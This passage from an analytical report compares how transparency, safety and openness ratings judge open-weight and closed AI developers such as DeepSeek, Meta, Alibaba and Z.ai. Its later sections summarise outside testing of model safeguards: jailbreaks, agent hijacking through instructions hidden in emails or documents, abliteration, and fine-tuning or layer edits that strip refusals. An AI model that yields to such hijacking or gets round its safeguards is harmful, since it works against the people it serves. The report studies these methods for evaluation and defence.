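Alibaba earned none of the ten points. Its disclosures otherwise closely match DeepSeek's, with the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. Alibaba scores higher than DeepSeek on three indicators because it explains how it labels and retires versions of its models, and describes protections for outside developers and for business customers.

A company that builds on Qwen 3 can therefore find some advice on defending its own product, but no list of the risks Alibaba considered and no account of the model's safety training that satisfied the scorers. For Alibaba, the FMTI team and its AI agent each found information the other had missed on 16 indicators, so both may have missed a relevant document, although Alibaba had the chance to correct its scores.

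### Open developers in the 2023 and 2024 editions

Disclosure on these topics was already weak in 2023, when the FMTI found all ten companies opaque about risks and mitigations, among other subjects. Three of the ten, Meta, Stability AI and Hugging Face, had open flagship models. They generally scored higher overall than the closed developers, but mainly because they disclosed more about data, labour and computing. The same was true in 2024, though the gap was smaller.

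Of the three open developers from 2023, only Meta is still in the index. AI21 Labs was in the closed group in 2023, with a total of 25. A comparison of the open averages over time would therefore mostly compare different companies, and under different rules.

Meta's score on risks and mitigations fell between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, it earned 25 of the 33 points for the model itself. Seventeen of those 33 points covered risks and mitigations, so Meta must have earned at least 9 of them, even if it earned all 16 of the others. In 2025, it earned 12 of the 30 points for the model itself and 1 of the 10 for risks and mitigations. Stricter rules explain some of the fall, but the missing report and unpublished test results also reduced the information available.

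### Other explanations for the scores

Five companies are too few to support general claims about open release. One point gained or lost by an open developer moves the group's average by 4 percentage points, so two more points would have closed the gap on mitigations. No larger sample is available, because the index already covers nearly every major company that fits its criteria and either agreed to take part or was too important to omit.

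The companies also differ in who wrote the report, who buys the model and where they have their headquarters, and these differences could explain the results. The table below compares open and closed developers within each category.

| Companies compared | Number (open, closed) | Risks (open, closed) | Mitigations (open, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5, 8 | 40%, 27.5% | 32%, 40% |
| Wrote their own report | 3, 4 | 60%, 40% | 47%, 55% |
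| FMTI team wrote the report | 2, 4 | 10%, 15% | 10%, 25% |
| Sell mainly to businesses | 2, 2 | 80%, 40% | 70%, 50% |
| Other business models | 3, 6 | 13%, 23% | 7%, 37% |
| United States | 2, 7 | 60%, 31% | 40%, 43% |
| Elsewhere | 3, 1 | 27%, 0% | 27%, 20% |

These scores depend heavily on who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own average 49% on risks and 51% on mitigations, while those whose reports the FMTI team wrote average 13% and 20%. The gap is wider than in the index as a whole, where company-written reports score about twice as high. Open developers trail on mitigations in both groups, so authorship cannot explain why they trail. Meta wrote its own report and earned no mitigation points, while Anthropic earned four without writing one, although it discussed its scores with the FMTI team at length.

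The split among open developers corresponds most closely to the type of customer they serve. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses and outscore the two closed companies that do the same, Amazon and Writer. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba run consumer products and score far below the closed companies with similar businesses. Demand from business customers for risk evaluations may explain this split, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which also have large consumer products, disclose so much more about mitigations than Meta does.

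A developer's home country explains less of the gap between open and closed developers than it appears to. Three of the five open developers are outside the United States, compared with one of the eight closed ones, and the gap on mitigations almost disappears among American companies. But the American open average of 40% covers only two companies, IBM at 80% and Meta at 0%, so it doesn't show a national pattern. AI21 Labs, from Israel, scores higher than most of the American companies on both risks and mitigations. The FMTI team acknowledges that its questions may reflect Western assumptions and that its searches may have missed some Chinese disclosures, even with a Chinese speaker's help.

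Meta's low scores, 20% on risks and 0% on mitigations, are the hardest to explain by circumstances. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI average 45% on risks and 65% on mitigations. Meta has comparable resources and, like them, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the largest developers, so its scores look like a choice about what to publish.

### Open releases that the flagship rule leaves out

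The index leaves out Google's Gemma and OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models because both developers have closed flagships. It scored OpenAI for o3, which was chosen as the flagship before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025.

This leaves out some of the most informative cases. OpenAI earned 60% on risks and 80% on mitigations for o3, a model whose weights it controls, but the FMTI does not measure whether it discloses as much about a model that anyone can retrain. An open and a closed model from OpenAI would also give a better comparison of open and closed release than IBM and Midjourney do, because the staff and commercial interests would be the same.

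Leaving gpt-oss and Gemma out of the open group could change the result. If they had been included with the same scores as o3 and Gemini 2.5, the open group's average on mitigations would have risen from 32% to 40%, level with the closed group, and its average on risks would have stayed at 40%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has scored the two model families under the 2025 rules.

Companies can also move between the open and closed groups when they change their flagship model, as Mistral did in 2025. Mistral scored 0% on risks and 20% on mitigations for its closed flagship. If it had been counted in the open group with the same scores, that group's lead on risks would have shrunk from 12.5 percentage points to about 2.

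Meta may be the next developer to shift to closed models. *Life After Llama*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta's newer Muse Spark model as a turn away from the open-weight strategy. If a future edition of the index scores Meta for a closed flagship, it will stop covering how Meta documents Llama, although people will still be running the copies they downloaded.

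## How do safety and openness ratings judge the same developers?

Other organisations rate many of the developers in the FMTI on different criteria. Safety ratings grade how well a company manages the dangers of its models, and openness ratings record which parts of a model outsiders can get. Releasing a model's weights can therefore help a developer in one rating and hurt it in another. For example, the FMTI credits DeepSeek for its downloadable weights, while a leading safety rating records the same release as a weakness.

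### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop advanced AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The index's Summer 2026 edition, published in July, has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

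Unlike the FMTI's yes-or-no questions, each of these indicators is a heading under which the institute's staff gather evidence from model cards, research papers, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for a whole domain. Not every expert grades every domain. The indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides which matter most.

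The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains into an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any one indicator contributed.

The table shows results for five companies known for open releases. The December 2025 grades come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

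| Developer | Model graded in 2026 | Weights | Overall, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Open | D- (0.88) | F | D+ |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | Open | F (0.47) | F | D |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Open | F (0.33) | F | Not graded |

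Only three of these five models were open. Their developers' overall scores average 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the six developers with closed flagships. Much of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead the index, but the other three still average 0.95. However, Alibaba failed risk assessment with a closed model, and Z.ai, whose model is open, scored well above xAI, whose model is closed and which scored 0.65 overall.

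### Why the open models failed on risk assessment

The risk assessment domain mainly covers severe dangers. The institute looks for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, speed up AI research, or deceive and manipulate people. It also looks for outside testing before release and rewards for people who report safety flaws. It found nothing under any of the domain's six indicators for DeepSeek-V4, Mistral Large 3, or Alibaba's closed model.

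The institute found slightly more for GLM-5. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment, although it lists CyberGym among Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. This apparent inconsistency is defensible because Anthropic used its results to judge how dangerous its model was, and Z.ai apparently did not.

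Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. A developer can earn a point on the FMTI for such an admission, but the safety experts grade what the company did, so they treat the admission as evidence of a gap.

The leading closed developers also have gaps here. The institute found no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations, and no company running controlled trials of whether the graded model makes people better at causing harm.

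Three companies in the table fell to an F between the two editions. One possible reason for DeepSeek's fall is that the institute found no safety report for V4, whereas the company had published one for R1, the model graded in December. Alibaba's fall can't be the result of opening its flagship, because both of its graded models were closed.

The institute's recommendations also suggest that open release was not the main problem. The institute asks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral to publish safety frameworks and governance structures and to take extreme risks more seriously, and it also asks Mistral to do better on safety tests. It does not ask any company, in its key recommendations, to withhold weights or make safeguards harder to remove.

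Meta is the only company in the table whose grades rose, and it had switched from an open flagship model, Llama 4 Maverick, to a closed one, Muse Spark. The institute graded Meta on the first in December and on the second in July. Meta published a long safety report on Muse Spark, with test results on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also named eight outside organisations that had helped with testing or related work. Meta concluded that the model would reach its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without mitigations, and that its mitigations reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

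Meta had withheld most of this kind of information for Llama 4, so it now tells the public far more about a model it controls than about one that anyone can download and modify. The switch to a closed model may not be the reason, because some of the experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude to advanced AI risks after a leadership reshuffle, and new US state laws require developers to publish risk assessments.

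Open release did make outside safety test results easier to find. The index includes results from four sets of these tests in the current harms domain. Muse Spark has no results on any of the four, while DeepSeek-V4, Mistral Large 3 and GLM-5.1 (an update of the graded GLM-5) have results on all of them. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, GLM-5.1 scored 0.94, the highest of the eight models tested, and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.40, the lowest. These scores are for the models as released, before anyone has tried to remove their safeguards.

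### The indicator on fine-tuning

One of the nine indicators on current harms assesses whether a company protects its model's safeguards from *fine-tuning*, further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The institute distinguishes between offering fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where its filters stay active, and releasing the full weights. Releasing the weights lets users disable every protection unless the model has *tamper-resistant* safeguards, which hold up when someone modifies the model.

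An open-weight developer could therefore do well on this indicator in principle, but the Future of Life Institute has recorded every release of frontier weights as having no tamper-resistant safeguards in all three editions whose evidence sheets appear below. The July 2025 sheet is from the institute's first edition of that year, and the December sheet is from its second.

| Edition | Frontier models with released weights | Companies that kept theirs closed |
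|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4 Z1 32B | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.6 | The same four and Alibaba |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Mistral Large 3 | The same five and Meta |

The safety rating counts open release against a developer, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) gives a point for it. Both positions are reasonable, since open release helps both researchers and people who want to remove the safeguards.

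The two indices also treat nondisclosure differently. If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or weight release, the institute assumes that outsiders have access to neither. This makes sense for weights, since nobody can download unreleased weights. But it lets a closed developer score well on this indicator without disclosing anything, whereas the FMTI gives no points for nondisclosure.

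In these sheets, "frontier" seems to mean a company's best model, regardless of how it compares with other companies' models. In July 2025 the institute treated GLM-4 Z1, which has 32 billion parameters, as a frontier model, but in December it treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion, as non-frontier. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but someone looking for a capable model to misuse wouldn't care whether its developer had a better one.

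Alibaba benefits most from this distinction. The institute records Alibaba's frontier weights as protected because the company keeps its Max models closed, although it released the rest of the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series without tamper-resistant safeguards.

The 2026 sheet is also less careful than it should be. In December the institute had noted that gpt-oss and Google's open Gemma models lacked tamper-resistant safeguards. In 2026 it dropped this remark for OpenAI and Google but kept it for the older or smaller open models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba, without explaining why. It cites the page for R1 as its source for DeepSeek-V4, a link to GLM-4.6 for GLM-5, and a web search for Mistral Large 3. The entries may well be correct, but they record only that the developers claimed no such safeguard, and they report no attempt to tamper with the models.

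If the experts weighted all nine indicators on current harms equally, this indicator would make up one ninth of one of six domains, or about 1.9% of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on it would add 4 ÷ 54, or about 0.07 points. DeepSeek would rise from 0.47 to 0.54 and still fail. An expert who cares a lot about open weights could give the indicator much more weight, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between open and closed developers.

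The same domain contains a user privacy indicator that gives credit to companies whose frontier weights people can run on their own machines, because a hospital or law firm can then use the model without sending its data to anyone. The institute therefore counts open weights as a danger in one indicator and a benefit in another. Its 2026 privacy sheet appears to contain a mistake, because it lists Meta's frontier weights as available for private hosting while the fine-tuning sheet lists the weights of Meta's Muse Spark as protected. The privacy entry was correct for Llama 4 and is probably left over from the previous edition.

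### Ratings of safety frameworks

A company's *safety framework* is its policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates these frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, depending on how fully the framework addressed it.

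Anthropic came first in the ratings with 34%, and the median was 18%. Meta scored 21% and Nvidia, which releases its Nemotron models openly, scored 16%. The ratings leave out all three companies with open flagship models in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but hadn't done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

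A missing score is easy to overlook in a ranking, and it makes open-weight developers look better than a zero would. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own domain on safety frameworks but, unlike SaferAI, grades companies that have no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- because the experts gave them a little credit for having safety teams.

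Meta's framework is the most useful case for open releases because Meta's flagship model was open when the company wrote the framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score for *risk modelling*, which means working out how a model could cause a particular disaster. Meta describes specific threat scenarios, such as an AI that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and names the abilities a model would need. An outsider with the weights could test for those abilities.

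The framework is weaker on protections. Meta scored 10% for its security measures against theft of the weights. It committed to stress-testing its safeguards only for models "not being considered for external release", which leaves out the models that outsiders will be able to modify. It also promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. This test covers only the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, so a developer could release a dangerous model if a similar one were already available.

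Some of SaferAI's other criteria fit open releases poorly. Once the weights are public, the criteria on theft hardly matter, and the criteria on monitoring apply only to the copies the company hosts.

SaferAI ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the AI Safety Index ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, and that Meta's were more explicit. Other ratings also count research and published test results, and Google DeepMind has more of both. The SaferAI scores don't measure whether a company keeps its commitments, and they predate the fuller framework Meta has since published.

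### Reporting on harm after release

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what developers tell the public after releasing a model, whereas safety frameworks mostly concern decisions before release. The partnership, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations. The report covers four practices: sharing information about how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

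It reports progress for two groups, the "practice leaders" and the rest of the field, so it doesn't give companies like DeepSeek or Meta a comparable score. The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest made limited progress on reporting incidents. The summary page rates their progress on usage information "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

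The report finds that companies that host their own services can study, without compromising privacy, how and why people use their models. DeepSeek, for example, could do this for its phone app but not for downloaded copies of its models.

Partnership on AI also found that developers underreport the impacts of open models partly because the existing reporting guidance is hard to put into practice. This explains missing usage data better than missing safety tests, which a developer can run before releasing a model.

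### Ratings of openness

Openness ratings start from the opposite concern, that companies use the word "open" too loosely, and they set out what a release should contain.

The *Model Openness Framework*, which Matt White and colleagues published in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest, Class III, requires the final weights, a description of the architecture, a technical report, evaluation results, and cards that document the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper, and weights saved partway through training. Each component also needs a suitable open licence.

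Under the *Open Source AI Definition*, published by the Open Source Initiative in the same year, a system either qualifies or doesn't, rather than being sorted into classes. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data can stay private if the developer can't legally share it. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission.

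The *European Open Source AI Index*, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates each model as open, partially open or closed on 14 features. It assesses weights and data separately for the base model and the finished model that people use, and also covers training code, several kinds of documentation, licences and ease of access. A company that releases only weights can earn some credit, but the index shows what is missing.

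None of the three has a requirement specifically about risk, so a developer doesn't have to list the risks it considered, test for dangerous abilities or measure whether its mitigations work. A model card may describe a model's limitations, and evaluation results may include safety tests, but a developer could meet the requirements for both with ordinary capability scores and a short warning about errors.

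A full release can still show researchers a lot about a developer's mitigations, even if the developer never published a list of them. Under the Open Source AI Definition, the developer has to describe how it filtered its data and supply the code for every stage of training, including the stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

Meta's licence for Llama forbids certain harmful uses. This is a common mitigation, but it disqualifies a model under the definition, which requires that users be free to use the model for any purpose. Developers of open models can still publish advice on responsible use, as long as the licence doesn't make it binding.

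### DeepSeek under every scheme

DeepSeek is the best company to compare across these schemes because it is the only one that both the FMTI and the AI Safety Index judged on an open flagship model in their latest editions. Both indices graded the same model, R1, in December 2025. The last three rows of the table apply each openness scheme's criteria to what DeepSeek released with R1 and are not official ratings.

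| Scheme | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI, December 2025 | R1 | 32 out of 100, with 1 of 5 points on risks and 1 of 5 on mitigations |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | R1 | D overall and D for risk assessment |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | V4 | F overall and F for risk assessment |
| The institute's fine-tuning indicator | R1, then V4 | Weights released, no tamper-resistant safeguards |
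| The institute's privacy indicator, 2026 | V4 | Weights available for private hosting |
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework | No score, because DeepSeek has no framework |
| Partnership on AI | Reporting after release | No comparable individual score |
| Model Openness Framework | R1 | Class III at best, because the training code is missing |
| Open Source AI Definition | R1 | Does not qualify, for the same reason |
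| European Open Source AI Index | R1 | Credit for weights and licence, none for training code |

Most of these differences follow from each scheme's purpose. The FMTI is for people who need information about a company, so it gives DeepSeek credit for describing R1's architecture and releasing its weights. The AI Safety Index is for people who want to know whether a company is prepared for severe risks, which good documentation of a model's architecture does little to show. SaferAI looks for commitments that outsiders can hold a company to. The openness schemes are for people who want to study, adapt or rebuild a model, and they would rate R1 the same whether it was harmless or dangerous.

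Some disagreements arise simply because the schemes assess different models. The FMTI scored Alibaba for the open Qwen 3, while the AI Safety Index graded its closed Max models. For Mistral, the FMTI scored the closed Medium 3, while the safety experts graded the open Large 3. Meta counts as open in the 2025 FMTI and closed in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Because the same company can count as open in one rating and closed in another, using these ratings to compare open and closed developers requires checking which model each grade covers.

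The schemes that cover severe risks give DeepSeek largely similar, poor results. The FMTI gave it no point for risk evaluation, the institute found no tests of dangerous abilities for V4, and SaferAI had no framework to score. The main exception to this lack of disclosure is R1's safety report, which came too late to earn credit under the FMTI's rule on timing. DeepSeek could improve its standing on all three without making its next model less open, by testing the model for dangerous abilities and publishing the results and a framework when it releases the weights.

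## What do released weights, code and data reveal about harms?

DeepSeek published no tests of dangerous abilities for V4, but outsiders measured some of those abilities within weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, used the public weights to run DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers in April and published scores for hacking, programming and science on 1 May (CAISI, 2026).

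What outsiders can learn depends on which parts of a model the developer releases:

| Released part | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|
| Weights | How readily the model gives dangerous help, how that changes when someone modifies it, and which internal parts are responsible |
| Training code | How the developer filtered the data and taught the model to refuse requests |
| Evaluation code | Exactly how the developer tested the model |
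| Training data | Whether the model learned from private, illegal or dangerous material, or from the answers to its own tests |

Most of the evidence below concerns weights, because that is all most open developers release.

### Testing the model as released

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the best closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks suited someone like a data analyst, and the hardest suited a security expert with ten years' experience.

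The models also attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model usually had ten runs of up to 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concludes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

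V4 Pro fits that range less well. It was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was never among the best at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found the model's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

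CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in three areas for which Z.ai had published no results: hacking, safeguard strength and *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of a model working for someone else. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded.

The results on safeguards were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI added a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which have no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. A business that read only the first result would greatly overestimate the safeguards.

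In an earlier round of tests in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the DeepSeek models much weaker on security. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow hijackers' instructions than agents built on leading American models.

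Outsiders can also repeat a test under conditions the developer may never have tried. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

### Modifying the model and studying its internals

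All of those tests work by prompting the model and reading its answers, which people can also do with a closed model, but having the weights allows much more. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers do with the weights. The study comes from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University.

Researchers chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed the most-cited papers that named one in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights, or 242 after removing duplicates that counted under more than one family. For comparison, the researchers found 137 papers that used the closed models GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3.

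Researchers almost always used the closed models only by prompting them. With open-weight models they did seven other things, and many papers did more than one:

| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continuing the original training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
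| Testing computer hardware | 1% |

Some of this work is directly relevant to harm. One group found that small edits to a single layer of a model could make it give unaligned answers about biotechnology and finance. Researchers in Singapore identified layers in Llama 2 and Mistral that were critical for safety, then edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks. Another team made types of images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time, including one that broke its safeguards.

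Not all 258 papers are safety studies. Miller and colleagues sorted them by technique rather than purpose, and most of the fine-tuning added new data, typically to make a model more knowledgeable or better at a task. The study also leaves out papers that only prompted an open-weight model, which is how AISI and CAISI do much of their testing. It is good evidence that weights make more kinds of research possible, but it doesn't measure how much of that research uncovers harms.

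Researchers can do a little of this work on closed models too. Some used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of hostile examples, and found that about 50,000 harmless examples also weakened them. But they had to work within the company's limits, which can change. OpenAI halved the amount of data users could upload while Miller and colleagues were working on their study.

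For open-weight models, tests of modified versions matter most. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound because people can remove a model's refusals by editing its weights, a technique called *abliteration*. CAISI did not test any abliterated version.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of modified versions. They knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Others can run such tests once the weights are released, but the release itself does not provide the results.

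### Training and evaluation code

Training code can show whether a developer did what it claims. DeepSeek, for example, says it filters harmful text out of its raw data. With the filtering code, an outsider could see which words or websites trigger removal and try the filter on sample text. DeepSeek hasn't released that code, so outsiders can't check its claim.

The details of a training data filter matter because filters miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones. Casper and colleagues describe one that needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model but removed many harmless documents. They also note that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Developers could show this by releasing the filter's code and a log of what it deleted.

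Published code doesn't prove that the developer used it, because the developer could have run a different version. Researchers are working on "proof of training" methods to verify that a model went through a particular training process.

Evaluation code is useful even to people who already have the weights. For example, CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 using a short prompt published by Z.ai, with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming test, also tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it uses different prompts, tools and token limits.

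Similarly, if a developer reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests in a safety test and outsiders get 80%, the outsiders can't tell whether the developer was careless or their own setup was different. This is the practical reason for the FMTI's reproducibility indicators.

### Training data

Released training data lets outsiders look for harmful material directly. They can search for home addresses and medical records, check images against lists of known illegal ones, or count documents that explain how to make a weapon. Prompting the model is a poor substitute, because a model that doesn't repeat someone's address in response to one prompt may do so with a different prompt or after fine-tuning.

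Miller and colleagues studied eight model families, none of which came with its pretraining data. They name BLOOM and OLMo as models with open, documented data, which allows closer study of how the data affects a model's biases and risks. The Open Source AI Definition can accept a detailed description in place of the data. Such a description may tell outsiders where the text came from, but it doesn't let them search the text for a particular person's name.

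Anyone with the training data could also search it for questions from the tests used to judge the model. Without the data, testers have to look for indirect signs that the model was trained on those questions. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified (74% against 79%) but further behind on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private (44% against 60%). Training on the public test could explain the difference, but so could the different kind of programming that PortBench requires.

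The same kind of overlap could make a model look safer than it is. A model trained on the questions in a public safety test may refuse those questions but answer others that are just as dangerous.

Even a thorough search of the training data can't establish everything a model can do. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless-looking text. They also describe an experiment with a model whose training data had left it ignorant about biological threats. It could still answer questions about those threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Clean data therefore provides some reassurance about what a model knows, but much less about what it can do with a search engine.

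### What none of them shows

Outsiders could have the weights, code and data and still not know which risks the developer considered. A pornography filter in the code shows that someone thought about pornography, but a missing filter for weapons could mean that the developer never considered weapons or that it judged the risk to be small. Outside tests reflect the testers' priorities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology because the US government worries about those subjects, so the tests don't show which risks worried Z.ai.

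The released files also don't contain the results of the developer's own tests or its reasons for releasing the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example. AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. The public knows the model could have been more dangerous because Moonshot's launch post explained how the company had measured and deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

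An outsider could not have worked this out from the weights, because the comparison is with a version that Moonshot never released. The account also needs outside testing, because nobody else could check Moonshot's figures until the weights came out.

The released files also can't show who uses the model, so the usual substitute is the number of downloads. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. CAISI takes this as a sign of low adoption, which is probably right for differences this large. But one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and download counts don't measure what they do with the model.

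Evidence of actual harm has to come from where the harm happens. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their evidence comes partly from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for such images online. They also point to thousands of text models on Hugging Face fine-tuned to disable safeguards. The existence of these models shows that there is demand for them, but not how people use them.

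After someone finds a harmful model, its weights can help show where it came from. Researchers have used weights alone to reconstruct which models descend from which, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. An investigator could use these methods to trace a modified copy to the original release, but not to the person who modified it.

The developer of an open-weight model often can't answer these last two questions either. But it knows which risks it considered, what it found and why it released the model, so it could publish all three.

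### Do open weights make risk reports unnecessary?

One could easily extend Meta's argument about Llama 4's running speed to claim that a developer need not publish a risk report if anyone can test its model.

Released weights let outsiders check claims about a model and correct them when they are wrong. For example, by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as models released two months earlier, but CAISI ran nine benchmarks and judged it about eight months behind.

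CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, then finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that the chance of success is:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 14 times higher. DeepSeek or anyone else can run V4 on CAISI's public benchmarks to check its results.

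People can't check a closed model nearly as well as an open one. CAISI measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in a configuration the public can't get, with some safeguards switched off. Researchers who tested GPT-4's mathematics through OpenAI's website could not find out which version they were using. A closed developer's risk report may be longer and more careful than anything Z.ai has published, but readers must take much more of it on trust.

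Being able to check results is especially valuable when the tester has an interest in them. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and has a mandate to assess Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek results, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The tests look careful, and CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results. But others can repeat the tests only in part, because CAISI keeps PortBench, its hijacking test and its safeguard questions private, which helps keep the answers out of future training data.

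Released weights, code and data make a developer's accurate risk report more credible. They don't replace the report, because outside testing takes money and skill, usually comes after release, and can miss some of a model's capabilities.

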